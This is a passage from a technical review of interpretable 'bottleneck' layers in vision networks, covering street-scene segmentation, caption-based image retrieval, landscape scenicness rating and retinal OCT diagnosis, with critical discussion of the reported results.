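The best bottleneck version scores 2.3 points of mIoU below the original network. But the later layers of every bottleneck version were trained for 10,000 extra steps, and the original network also lost 2.3 points when Losch and colleagues gave it the same extra training without a bottleneck. This longer-trained network is the fair baseline because it differs from the bottleneck versions only in lacking the named layer. Compared with it, adding the layer after block 4 doesn't reduce mIoU, while adding it after the pyramid reduces mIoU by 3.4 points and adding it at the penultimate layer reduces it by 11.1.

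Losch and colleagues attribute the drop in mIoU after further training to the training error, which is based on per-pixel correctness rather than mIoU. Pixel accuracy did rise slightly. That explanation is probably incomplete, since PSPNet's original training used the same kind of error. Losch and colleagues also trained on smaller image crops because of limited hardware, and they dropped an extra training target that the original network had used.

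The loss in accuracy from inserting a bottleneck doesn't change steadily with depth. Features in the first blocks are presumably too simple for a linear detector to find a headlight or a torso. Near the end, the features are already specialised for the 19 classes, and few layers remain to combine parts into objects.

In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) repeated the experiment on two networks they had trained themselves. The second, MS-OCRNet, is a newer design that also builds on ResNet-101.

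| Position of the named layer | PSPNet, mIoU | MS-OCRNet, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| After stage 3 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After stage 4 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| After stage 5 | – | 77.3 |
| After the pyramid | 74.7 | – |

Stages 3 and 4 are the same positions as blocks 3 and 4. PSPNet again lost almost nothing with the bottleneck at stage 4, and of the three positions it lost the most at the pyramid. MS-OCRNet lost between 1.4 and 2.3 points at every position. The comparison isn't quite even, because the later layers of the bottleneck versions had 60 more rounds of training than the unmodified networks. MS-OCRNet had also reached 85.1 elsewhere with more data and longer training, and nobody has shown that it would keep that score with a named layer.

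### The number of concepts

In the 2019 experiments, accuracy depends most clearly on the list of concepts when the bottleneck layer is placed after the pyramid. The full list has 351 parts and 26 materials, and the shortest has five parts and one material.

| Concepts | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | 95.7 | 76.4 |
| 162 | 95.7 | 76.0 |
| 70 | 94.3 | 72.8 |
| 36 | 93.3 | 65.1 |
| 6 | 82.1 | 26.0 |

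With all 377 concepts, the network matches the fair baseline even at this position. Pixel accuracy stays above 93% when the list is cut to 36 concepts, but mIoU falls by 11 points, so Losch and colleagues' description of performance as fairly robust to shorter lists fits only pixel accuracy. The mIoU loss is presumably in the rarer classes, since roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street image.

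Reducing the number of concepts from 162 to 70 lowered mIoU by 3.2 points. Furniture and household appliances were already gone, and this step removed animal-related concepts, among others. Cityscapes has no animal classes, but channels named after parts of animals seem to have helped the network label streets.

Losch and colleagues tested more directly whether the choice of concepts matters by comparing hand-picked relevant concepts with concepts drawn from those they considered irrelevant. The relevant ones gave higher pixel accuracy for short lists, but the difference was negligible at 86 concepts. They suggest that a list of that length is more than complete, so the choice no longer matters. For this comparison they did not report mIoU, which might have shown a difference on small classes.

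The result makes sense because the later layers receive each channel's actual value, which is a weighted sum of thousands of features. The value for "sofa cushion" is presumably low everywhere on a street, but it may be slightly higher on a soft, rounded car than on a brick wall. Eighty-six such values can preserve much of what the original features contained, whatever the channels are named. High accuracy with a named layer is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the concepts its channels are named after.

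### Raw scores and probabilities

Another result in the 2021 article points the same way. Softmax is the usual function for turning scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_d exp(s_d)

Losch and colleagues use it to train the detectors but do not apply it to the scores they pass on. When they also applied it to the layer's output, after the pyramid, mIoU fell from 74.7 to 43.0.

Softmax keeps only the differences between scores. If "car wheel", "car door" and "headlight" score 5, 2 and −1 at one location and 9, 6 and 3 at another, both locations get the same probabilities, about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. Softmax also shrinks the differences among unlikely concepts to almost nothing, and the 59 part probabilities have to sum to 1 even on plain asphalt, which shows none of the parts.

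A person reading the layer would mainly want to know which part and which material the network detects. The probabilities preserve this, but the later layers evidently depend on much of the information that the probabilities remove. The problem of leakage is whether that extra information still fits the channel's name. A more benign possible explanation is that the later layers had learned to work with features on a very different scale and never fully adapted to small probabilities.

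### Deleting the evidence for buildings

If a network recognises buildings by their windows, doors, roofs and walls, removing these concepts should stop it from recognising buildings. To test this, Losch and colleagues set every positive score for building-related concepts to zero, left the other scores unchanged and recomputed the predictions for the whole validation set. They did the same for three kinds of vehicle. The table shows the IoU of six classes with the bottleneck layer after block 4.

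| Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |

Buildings and cars disappear completely, while most unrelated classes hardly change, which is evidence that the deletion doesn't just disrupt the network as a whole. The side effects mostly make sense. Bicycles and motorbikes both have wheels and handlebars, so deleting the bicycle's parts also removes most motorbikes. Trucks have only two parts of their own on the list, a wheel and a windscreen, and the network apparently recognises them largely by the parts of cars.

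The drop for walls may not mean that the network misses real walls, because IoU also falls when a network labels other things as walls. In an example image, the network relabelled the whole building as "wall". If it often does this, the 2.8 could come mainly from false walls and be a poor measure of how well the network finds real ones.

The same deletions leave a higher IoU when made after the pyramid, at 25.5 for buildings, 25.7 for cars, 22.4 for motorbikes and 39.1 for bicycles. The pyramid has already mixed in features from the rest of the image, so other channels probably carry some evidence for the missing class. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, Losch (2024) reports that many concepts give evidence for many classes, and that the concepts for people and vehicles are the most clearly separated.

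The test shows that the answers depend on these channels, but not that the "door" channel represents only doors, because setting it to zero deletes everything the channel carries. Losch and colleagues also propose the opposite test, adding missing evidence to see whether the label becomes correct, but they report figures only for deletions, so it is still unclear how often a person could repair a wrong label by correcting a concept.

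### Three patterns of error

Engineers can also use the layer to look for the cause of a wrong label. Losch and colleagues used the version with 70 concepts after the pyramid, where the final classifier sees only a 3×3 neighbourhood of the layer. They averaged each concept's scores over these nine locations, giving 70 numbers for each pixel label. They then grouped errors with similar numbers, compared each group with the nearest group of correct predictions, and described three patterns.

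The detectors were sometimes wrong. In one group of 41 errors, the network labelled construction beacons as people with over 90% confidence. The score for "skin" was more than four standard deviations above its average, and the score for "foot" was usually high too. The colour of the beacons is a likely cause. In another case, the network labelled a person's shadow on the road as a person. The shadow had high scores for parts of a person, especially "foot".

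In other cases the evidence conflicts. For a person standing between parked cars, the scores for person parts were clear, but the scores for car parts, which had spread from the surroundings, were even higher. The network predicted "car", also with high confidence.

Evidence can also be missing, mostly in dark or blurred areas. But in one case, a person stood in a doorway with their legs plainly visible, and the detectors for "leg", "torso" and "foot" all failed. The network classified the person as "building". The information was probably lost before it reached the named layer.

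These descriptions are more useful than a wrong label alone, since an engineer might respond to the beacon errors by training on more pictures of roadworks. It is less clear how general the patterns are. For the person class, the method found 1,105 groups of errors, averaging 32 samples but only 1.3 images each, so most groups consist of neighbouring pixels in a single photograph. The car example is broader than most, with errors from nine images.

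### Which pixels to trust

Losch and colleagues also used the concept scores to estimate when a label is reliable. For each of the 19 classes, they trained a small network to predict from the named layer alone whether the class is present, and used its output as the confidence in that label. When they ranked all pixels by this confidence, the top 76.3% were labeled with 99% accuracy. Since about 5% of all pixels are mislabeled, roughly a fifth of the remaining pixels must be mislabeled, so the ranking separates reliable labels from doubtful ones.

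However, an ordinary method that uses the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities, and needs no concepts, did marginally better. The concept-based estimate has the advantage of letting an engineer see which classes lack suitable evidence. Classes with directly related concepts on the list had a better ranking than those without, which suggests what to add to the list.

### The network after the layer

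In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (2020), which uses named layers to judge landscapes, Marcos, Fong and colleagues object that a "highly non-linear decoder" turns the concepts into the answer, making the relationship between the two hard to study. If the answer were a weighted sum, one could read off that a car wheel adds, say, 2 to the score for "car". Instead, the concepts after block 4 pass through another block of ResNet-101, the pyramid module and the classifier, so inspecting them doesn't show how the network combines them. A wheel may count for a car next to a door and against it next to a saddle. The pyramid module also lets concepts at the far end of the street affect the label.

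This objection is stronger because the layer's effect on performance depends on its position. Adding the layer avoids a loss in performance only where much of the network comes after it. At the penultimate layer, where the route from concepts to answer is short and easy to study, it lowers performance by 11 points.

One can still learn something about a complicated function by changing its inputs, as the deletion test does. The small networks that estimate confidence also partly answer the objection, because they approximate the main network's decisions with one or two layers. But an approximation can be right about most pixels and still give the wrong reason for a particular one. The objection hardly matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the evidence for a person was present, but it matters a great deal if the question is why the network ignored that evidence.

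### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Named layers need labels, and designers have to guess which concepts will be enough. The 2021 article therefore adds an unsupervised bottleneck, which learns its own categories from the segmentation task. Only one channel in a group may be active at each location. Training can't use such an abrupt choice directly, so Losch and colleagues approach it gradually by dividing the scores by a temperature T before applying softmax.

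With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and T = 1, the outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 0.1, the first is almost exactly 1 and the others are almost 0. During training, T falls from 1 to 0.01. After training, the system sets the highest channel to 1 and the rest to 0. An alternative that penalised uncertain outputs worked much less well. In its best case, mIoU fell from 74.0 to 36.7 when only the highest channel could be active.

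With the falling temperature, PSPNet reached 77.5 mIoU with a single group of 50 channels after its pyramid, compared with 77.6 unmodified. Only 40 of the channels were ever active. MS-OCRNet reached 78.0 with 23 active channels after stage 5, compared with 79.6 without a bottleneck. The loss was substantial only at stage 3 of PSPNet, where the best result was 73.3.

Softmax alone can't explain the named layer's drop to 43.0, because the unsupervised layer at the same position uses an even stricter form of softmax and loses nothing. The unsupervised layer has the advantage of learning together with the layers after it, but it can also choose its own categories. The drop more likely occurs because the 70 named concepts, reduced to probabilities, hold too little information for the task.

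The channels have no names until a person looks at what activates them. In MS-OCRNet, separate channels respond to roads, buildings, people and riders. These concepts are nearly the same as the 19 output classes, an overlap that Losch and colleagues had avoided when they chose the named concepts. So someone who asks why the network labelled a pixel "person" learns that the channel for people was active.

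### AUiC, a score for inspectability

The 2021 article proposes the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC) to compare named, unsupervised and ordinary layers. AUiC measures how closely each channel's map matches a concept people have marked in the images.

A channel outputs continuous values, so one first chooses a threshold and treats everything above it as "present". Let M be the pixels above the threshold and L the pixels labelled with a concept, with M̄ and L̄ for all the other pixels. The match is the average of two IoUs, one for presence and one for absence:

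m = ½ (|M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L| + |M̄ ∩ L̄| / |M̄ ∪ L̄|)

The second term keeps the measure from favouring large concepts. With plain IoU, a channel trained on hair matched "torso" best, at 0.07. With m, its best matches were "person" at 0.57 and "hair" at 0.55.

For each channel k, one takes the threshold and concept that give the highest match, m_k. AUiC then asks what share of the K channels reaches a level ξ, and averages this share over all levels from 0.5 to 1:

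AUiC = (2/K) ∫ Σ_k 1[m_k ≥ ξ] dξ, with ξ running from 0.5 to 1

The bracket is 1 if the channel reaches the level and 0 otherwise. The levels start at 0.5 because a channel that never responds still scores almost 0.5 for a rare concept, since it gets none of the concept's presence right but nearly all of its absence. A channel contributes 2m_k − 1 if m_k is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Three channels with matches of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 contribute 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so their AUiC is the mean, 0.33. A perfect layer would score 1.

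On Broden, which covers 729 concepts of many kinds, ordinary layers scored below 0.05 and named layers up to 0.2. On the 19 Cityscapes classes, unsupervised layers raised scores from about 0.05 or 0.1 to nearly 0.6, the largest gain. At stage 3, only the named layers improved on the ordinary ones. In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele reported an early test on parts of street objects, using just 11 labelled images. Scores rose from under 0.1 to over 0.3 with named layers. They labelled 100 images for the 2021 article.

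A score of 0.2 is a clear improvement but still low, since it corresponds to an average match of about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 of a channel that never responds. AUiC also counts a match with any concept, including one the channel isn't named after. The "hair" channel matched "person" slightly better than hair. In MS-OCRNet, the channel trained on "arm" matched "torso" best, although the test labels included arms. AUiC therefore doesn't measure concept accuracy, and it can be fairly high for a layer whose names are all slightly wrong.

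A person reading the layer also doesn't know the best threshold. Losch and colleagues measure how much the choice matters with a stability score, which is high if a channel matches its concept at almost any threshold. After the pyramid, the score was 0.099 for both the original and the named layer, and 0.947 for the unsupervised layer, whose outputs are always 0 or 1. Naming the channels therefore didn't make their raw values easier to read, and anyone correcting "door" by hand would first have to find out which value means that a door is there. Applying softmax to a named layer doubled its stability to 0.20, but its AUiC fell by two thirds, to 0.07.

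## Attribute and sentence bottlenecks for scene judgement and image retrieval

A sentence is less restrictive than the street concepts that Losch and colleagues had to choose before training, because it can mention anything in the vocabulary. In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) replaced each image with a generated caption and ten generated questions with answers. They then used this text alone to list which of 80 kinds of object an image shows and to find other images with similar content.

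### From an image to a caption and ten answers

The system has four components. The first three receive image features from VGG-19, a network pretrained on ImageNet whose weights stay frozen.

1. A captioner generates one sentence about the image.
2. An answering model takes a question and the image. It represents the image, the question and the dialogue so far as three lists of 512 numbers, multiplies them position by position, and turns the result into words.
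3. A question generator starts from the image features and the caption. After each question, it receives the answer and uses both to generate the next question.
4. An encoder, which is another LSTM, reads the caption and then the ten question-answer pairs. Its final state, 512 unnamed numbers, goes to the layer that solves the task.

The text is a bottleneck because the encoder receives no image features. Both the questions and the answers carry information about the image, since the generator has access to it. Even without an answer, "What colour is the bus?" suggests that the image contains a bus.

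Training has two phases. In the first, the captioner and the answering model learn to reproduce human text from Visual Dialog, a dataset that gives each COCO photograph one caption and ten questions with answers. In the second, the question generator and the encoder learn together for one task. The generator begins by imitating the human questions, but once it does this well, only the error on the task remains. For retrieval, that error is

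max(0, m − φ(q)·φ(d⁺) + φ(q)·φ(d⁻))

where φ is the encoder's output, q is the query image, d⁺ is an image with similar content and d⁻ is one with less similar content. It has the same form as ALE's basic loss, with a margin of m instead of 1.

### Accuracy from text alone

The table gives mean average precision for the 80 object labels, in per cent.

| Input to the final layer | mAP |
|---|---|
| Image features | 61.1 |
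| Generated caption | 51.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 49.9 |
| All generated text | 56.0 |
| All generated text and image features | 64.2 |
| Human caption, questions and answers | 72.2 |

The text bottleneck scored about five points below the image-feature baseline, which is fairly weak because Bucher and colleagues trained only a final layer on the frozen features. Fine-tuning the whole network would probably have widened the gap.

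Adding the generated text to the image features raised the score by three points, although the system had computed that text from features of the same frozen network. The gain must come from what the captioner and the answering model had learned from human captions and dialogues. Human text scored 16 points higher than generated text, so most of the loss comes from errors and omissions in the generated text rather than from using text at all.

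The retrieval test counts two photographs as similar if their human-written captions share words, with more weight on rare words. It doesn't use direct human judgements of similarity. The score is higher when a system places similar images near the top of its list, and the table gives the area under the curve of this score for lists of up to 128 images.

| System | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
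| Image features | 72.7 |
| Image features and generated caption | 75.1 |
| Generated caption | 73.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 71.9 |
| All generated text, compared by word counts | 75.1 |
| All generated text, with the learned encoder | 79.9 |

The full system leads the strongest baseline by 4.8 points. The paper's introduction claims a 10% gain over methods based on image features, which fits the relative increase from 72.7 to 79.9 (7.2 points). The same sentence gives a 5% loss on object labels, but that figure is in points.

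The measure also favours text because it uses human captions to define which images are similar. A system that predicts captions is therefore predicting the kind of text used to score it, and the generated caption alone did slightly better than image features. A test with human judgements of similarity could have given a different result.

### Fine-tuning and the meaning of the words

Bucher and colleagues describe the captioner and the answering model as oracles trained independently of the main task, but they also report that fine-tuning both on the tasks improved results considerably. For retrieval from questions and answers alone, the area under the curve rose from 65.7 with a generic answering model to 71.9 with the adapted one.

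The dialogues also varied with the tuning task. After tuning for retrieval, 85% mentioned colour and 81% asked "how many", compared with 42% and 39% after tuning for object labels. Dialogues for object labels more often contained "eating" and "wearing", which point to food and clothes. Such a shift is harmless because the system is only asking about what matters for the task.

A shift in meaning would be more serious. Suppose the encoder has learned to treat "red" as evidence for a bus because many buses in the training images are red. Training for object labels then favours the answer "red" even for a blue bus, since this false answer improves the final label. Continued training on human answers would counteract this, but the paper doesn't mention any during fine-tuning or compare the accuracy of the answers before and after. Its word counts show what the dialogues are about but don't measure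 their accuracy.

A person can edit the text and repeat the search. In one example, Bucher and colleagues edited two answers, replacing zebras with cows and adding one more animal, to show how the retrieved images change. They don't report how often such edits have the intended effect.

### Using the text to find failures

If the answer is based on the text, a reader should be able to spot wrong answers from it. Bucher and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random images, for which the system had missed 614 object labels and added 588 false ones. Participants looked for labels that the text would cause the system to miss (a horse that neither the caption nor the dialogue mentions) or add wrongly (a car in a kitchen).

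| | Actual errors | Flagged by participants | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed labels | 614 | 379 | 308 |
| False labels | 588 | 485 | 213 |

The participants found half of the missed labels and 36% of the false ones, which together made up 43% of all errors. They were right 81% of the time when they flagged a label as missed, but only 44% of the time when they flagged one as false.

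The system's mAP on these images rose from 54.3% to 84.2% when participants rejected 4% of the labels as suspicious, and to 79.8% when an automatic classifier rejected 7%. Rejecting 7% based on the system's own confidence raised it only to 66.1%.

However, the participants saw the photograph as well as the text. A participant who saw a horse in the photograph but not in the text could have corrected the label. The study had no group that saw only the text, and none that saw the photograph with the predicted labels, so it couldn't measure how much the text contributed. The automatic classifier also received image features, which may partly explain why it outperformed the confidence scores.

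### Rating landscapes from named features

A person can read the caption and the dialogue but can't see how the encoder turns them into an answer. Work on landscape photographs tried to make this step readable too. The task is to predict scenicness, or how beautiful people find a place. Visitors to the website Scenic-Or-Not give scores from 1 to 10 to photographs from a grid covering Great Britain. Because the scores are a matter of taste, a user who disagrees with a prediction can't easily tell whether the model made a mistake, and would want to know what the prediction depends on.

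Seresinhe, Preis and Moat (2017), in *Using deep learning to quantify the beauty of outdoor places*, computed named features with networks that others had trained. They used 102 attributes from the SUN Attributes database (such as "trees", "wire" and "shopping"), 205 kinds of outdoor place, and measures of colour. A linear model then took a weighted sum of the features.

Accuracy was measured by Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that a model ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. The linear model reached 0.544, and convolutional networks fine-tuned directly on the ratings reached up to 0.658. Ignoring ties, the linear model ranked about 77% of pairs correctly and the best convolutional network about 83%.

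Seresinhe and colleagues learned things from the weights that a direct network would not have shown. Valleys and coasts raise the predicted rating, as one would expect, but so do castles and viaducts, while large areas of grass lower it. Other weights are harder to interpret. Both "no horizon" and "open area" lower the rating, which the paper links to a theory that people evolved to like places with both a view and somewhere to hide. This could also be an effect of overlapping features, since each weight measures what a feature adds when about 300 others stay the same.

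### SIAM and its linear readout

In the 2017 model, the ratings never influenced the attribute detectors. In *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019) trained the detectors and the rating together. Their system, SIAM, uses a ResNet-50 to compute an 11×11 map for each of 33 SUN attributes that they considered relevant to landscapes. Each map shows where in the photograph the network detects an attribute such as "still water".

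The average over each map gives the probability of the attribute, which training compares with the human label. For the rating, SIAM multiplies each map A_i by a learned template T_i and adds up the results:

z_i = Σ_p T_i(p) A_i(p)

y = b + Σ_i w_i z_i

Here p runs over the 121 locations, w_i is the weight of attribute i, and b is a constant. The template lets an attribute's effect on the rating vary by location. For example, farming raises the rating in the lower half of the picture and lowers it in the top third. The rest of the calculation from attributes to rating is addition, so one can list exactly how many points each attribute contributed.

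Marcos and colleagues left a constant out of the first formula so that an attribute would contribute only if the network detected it. As they describe the design, however, the map of a clearly absent attribute can still affect the rating, because a map average of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and a clearly absent attribute has a negative average.

Training alternates between 11,414 SUN images, which have attribute labels, and 150,000 Scenic-Or-Not images, which have ratings, so no photograph needs both. The rating error has a tenth of the weight of the attribute error, to keep the network from improving its ratings by making its attribute predictions worse.

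The next table compares SIAM with an unrestricted ResNet-50. The root mean square error is in points on the ten-point scale, and the last column shows average precision on SUN test images.

| System | Kendall's τ | Rating error | Attribute precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 0.640 | 0.987 | – |
| SIAM, detectors frozen | 0.496 | 1.24 | 0.331 |
| SIAM, trained jointly | 0.607 | 1.01 | 0.418 |

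Joint training removed most of the loss and made the attributes more accurate. Marcos and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tasks are related. The attributes may have improved partly because the joint stage trained the network for longer on the SUN labels.

The Scenic-Or-Not photographs have no attribute labels, so four people labelled 90 of them for a separate check. Joint training raised average precision on these from 0.449 to 0.501, about the same as the average agreement between the annotators, 0.496. Marcos and colleagues conclude that one can trust the attributes when interpreting a rating. The check is evidence against the worry that joint training makes the attribute names inaccurate, but an agreement of 0.496 also means that people often disagreed about which attributes a photograph shows. The labels also constrain only the average of each map, not where its high values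 fall, and the templates use those locations.

Marcos and colleagues then looked at the photographs on which SIAM and the unrestricted network disagreed most. Some errors were easy to trace to a wrongly detected attribute. In one photograph SIAM mistook a reflection in water for a road, which lowered the rating, and in another it mistook a reflection on a lake for ice, which raised it. Other ratings were wrong even though the attributes had no obvious mistakes. "Transport" covers a vintage tram as well as a lorry, so it can't represent the tram's charm. In a photograph of a landfill, the positive contributions of "rugged" and "mountain" outweighed the dirt that SIAM had detected.

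### CSIB and its groups of attributes

In a linear readout, a road lowers the rating by the same amount whether it crosses a mountain pass or an industrial estate. In 2020, Marcos and colleagues replaced the linear readout with one that depends on combinations. Their system, CSIB, predicts a single probability for each of the 102 SUN attributes and combines these into groups:

z_i = ∏_j a_j^(G_ij)

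Here a_j is the probability of attribute j, and G_ij is its weight in group i. The weights in a group are never negative and add up to 1. The product acts as a soft "and", because a group is fully active only if all its attributes are present.

Suppose a group gives equal weight to "rugged" and "ice" and is worth 2 points. If both probabilities are 0.9, the group's value is 0.9 and it adds 1.8 points. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the value is √0.09 = 0.3 and it adds 0.6 points. A linear readout with the same weights would add 1 point in the second case.

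The rating is the average over all training photographs, 4.43, plus the contributions of the K groups that matter most for the image. Randomly chosen attributes seldom occur together, so random groups would hardly ever be active and the system could not learn from them. CSIB therefore first looks for 150 groups that differ from each other and occur in some images but not all. The whole network then trains on attributes and ratings together.

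| System | Kendall's τ | Rating error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 0.645 | 0.940 |
| CSIB, 1 group per image | 0.580 | 1.111 |
| CSIB, 2 groups | 0.603 | 1.037 |
| CSIB, 5 groups | 0.609 | 1.018 |

The groups didn't make the ratings more accurate than SIAM's. Each system's τ was 0.03 to 0.04 lower than that of its own unrestricted baseline, and rating error rose by 8% for CSIB, compared with about 2% for SIAM. The systems were tested on different images, and SIAM's maps also recorded where each attribute appears, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. But if combinations of attributes were essential to judging a landscape, the linear version would probably have done noticeably worse.

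The groups make explanations shorter. Only nine of the 150 groups ever shift the rating by more than half a point, and they involve 27 attributes. SIAM needs many more attributes per image to reach the same τ. But with groups, one can no longer consider the attributes one at a time. If a user of SIAM corrects "ice" by hand, the rating changes by an amount that doesn't depend on the other attributes. In CSIB, setting "ice" to zero switches off every group that includes it, along with whatever "rugged" contributed to those groups, and a different group may then enter the top five. Neither paper tests such corrections.

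Joint training again helped a lot, since τ was 0.468 before it. Attribute precision on SUN hardly changed, at 0.610 for a network trained only on attributes and 0.601 for CSIB. The attribute outputs therefore became much more useful for rating landscapes without becoming better at detecting attributes, at least on SUN images. They may have adapted to British landscape photographs, as SIAM's did in the check on 90 images. They may also have picked up information about beauty beyond the attributes they are named after.

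Marcos and colleagues also ran both networks on 1.7 million outdoor photographs from Flickr. These photographs have no ratings, so the team averaged the predictions within each square of a map and compared them with the average Scenic-Or-Not rating there. On the coarsest map, τ was 0.621 for CSIB and 0.624 for the unrestricted network, and CSIB had the smaller rating error, 0.679 against 0.749. The team suggests that the unrestricted network's lead on Scenic-Or-Not is partly due to overfitting. That is plausible, but CSIB's predictions also stay closer to the average, as the paper notes for very high and very low ratings, and such predictions tend to have smaller errors in a comparison this coarse.

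The explanations for single photographs also need some care. CSIB overrated a picture of a rock face with graffiti, and Marcos and colleagues point out that no attribute covers graffiti. But the missing attribute can't be the whole reason, because the unrestricted network, which has no list of attributes, also overrated the picture, giving it 6.65 when people had given it 2.11.

The later paper *Social media and deep learning capture the aesthetic quality of the landscape* adds a side channel, so its final model receives ratings from an unrestricted network as well as the SUN attributes.

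### Groups of objects in scene recognition

Daniels and Metaxas (2018), in *Scenarios*, had already used groups of concepts to recognise kinds of scene, such as a dining room or an office. In their network, ScenarioNet, a scenario is a set of objects that often occur together. A screen belongs to one scenario with a keyboard and a mouse and to another with a remote control and a cable box.

The scenarios come from a table A that records which objects appear in which training images. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product reproduces it:

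A ≈ min(WH, 1)

W lists how important each object is to each scenario, and H lists how strongly each scenario is present in each image. With the cap at 1, a computer and a television can each count fully as a screen without a room that has both counting double.

ScenarioNet then replaces the last layers of VGG-16 with a layer that predicts 25 or 70 scenario values per image, depending on the dataset. A linear classifier predicts the kind of scene from these values alone. The table gives its percentage accuracy on three datasets.

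| Input to the scene classifier | SUN RGB-D | ADE20K | MIT Indoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unrestricted | 53.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| ScenarioNet | 52.0 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| Unnamed layer of the same size | 45.8 | 78.7 | 72.2 |
| Probabilities of single objects | 48.3 | 72.6 | 61.9 |
| 102 SUN attributes | 42.9 | 70.5 | 65.5 |

ScenarioNet lost only one or two points on the first two datasets but nearly seven on MIT Indoor, probably in part because only about a fifth of that dataset's training images had object labels. An unnamed layer of the same size did no better on any of the three, so the loss seems to occur because the layer is narrow, not because it has to represent objects. ScenarioNet's lead over single objects and attributes is less informative, because Daniels and Metaxas trained its layer for scenes and objects together and the others only for objects or attributes.

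ScenarioNet, as Daniels and Metaxas describe it, is a bottleneck because the classifier's only input is the scenarios the network detects. Marcos and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, still doubt that its decision necessarily depends on those scenarios. A better objection is that nobody named the scenarios, so a reader has to interpret each one from its list of objects. These lists also change during training, partly in response to errors in classifying the scene. A scenario can be present even when some of its objects are missing, so it is often unclear whether its value is right.

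One can still check which objects the scenarios imply by multiplying the predicted scenario values by W, which gives a score for each object. These scores were almost as accurate as those of a network trained to predict the objects directly. Better object detection would probably help more than better grouping. In *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (2022), a follow-up to ScenarioNet, a classifier given the true list of objects recognised scenes more accurately than one using visual features. Its accuracy fell when it used predicted objects instead.

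## Medical diagnosis through segmented tissue and named findings

Doctors already have lists of findings to look for, whereas researchers working on landscapes had to borrow a list of attributes made for scenes in general. When radiologists find a nodule (a small lump) in a lung, they note how round it is, how sharp its edge looks and whether it contains calcium, and use these findings to judge how likely it is to be cancer. Researchers can use such notes as concept labels. LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, has ratings from up to four radiologists for eight findings, along with each radiologist's suspicion of cancer. Koh and colleagues later used recorded findings from knee x-rays in the same way.

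### A tissue map of the retina

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected infrared light to make a three-dimensional scan of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads these scans and recommends how soon a patient should see a specialist. The work was a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

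1. A segmentation network gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels. Twelve are tissues, fluids or other regions, such as "intraretinal fluid", and three mark image faults, such as a blink.
2. A classification network receives only this map. It outputs probabilities for four recommendations (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only) and for ten diagnoses.

Eye specialists hand-labelled only three to five of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans to train the segmentation network. The trained network then produced segmentation maps for 14,884 scans of patients whose diagnoses were known, and the classification network learned from those maps.

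The segmentation map is a strict bottleneck. Each point has exactly one label, so the map can't carry slight differences in a score, and the segmentation network isn't trained on diagnostic errors. When Losch and colleagues reduced their street concepts to probabilities, accuracy fell sharply. The retinal system works with even less information per point, probably because its designers chose labels that distinguish the relevant diagnoses. The classification network still receives about 4.5 million points, which preserve the shape and thickness of each tissue.

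De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the right recommendation. Its error rate was 5.5%. Eight human experts saw the same scans. The best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six did significantly worse. When the experts also saw a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them did about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral.

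An end-to-end network trained on the same 14,884 scans also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the tissue map didn't measurably reduce accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the two-stage system, which had the extra hand-labelled scans and averaged 25 predictions per patient instead of five.

### Several maps for an unclear scan

The system averages the 25 predictions it gets by applying each of five classification networks to the map from each of five segmentation networks. The segmentation networks have the same design, but each started from different random weights and was trained on the scans in a different order. Their maps agree where the scan is clear and differ where a region could plausibly be more than one tissue.

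In a hypothetical example, two of five maps of a retina show a layer lifted by new blood vessels, which need urgent treatment, and the other three show it lifted by harmless deposits. If the classification networks output a 0.9 probability of "urgent" for each of the first two maps and 0.1 for each of the other three, the average is 0.42. A doctor who looks through the maps can see that the recommendation depends on what is under that layer.

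### A second make of scanner

The system was trained on scans from one type of machine. When 116 patients were scanned with another company's machine, the system's error rate was 46.6%. The new scans had higher contrast, and the segmentation network marked retinal layers that didn't exist.

Specialists then labelled slices from 152 scans made with the new machine. De Fauw and colleagues retrained the segmentation network on scans from both machines and left the classification network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four patients out of 116. Five retinal specialists, who also had the notes and photographs, made two to four errors each. In a small trial with a third make of scanner, six labelled scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

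The named layer has a practical advantage, because adapting to the new machine required no new diagnoses. An end-to-end network might also adapt with 152 scans, but the paper reports results for its end-to-end network only on the first machine. The test is also evidence that the names can be trusted, because the classification network had not been trained on maps from the new machine and so can't have relied much on peculiarities of the old machine's maps.

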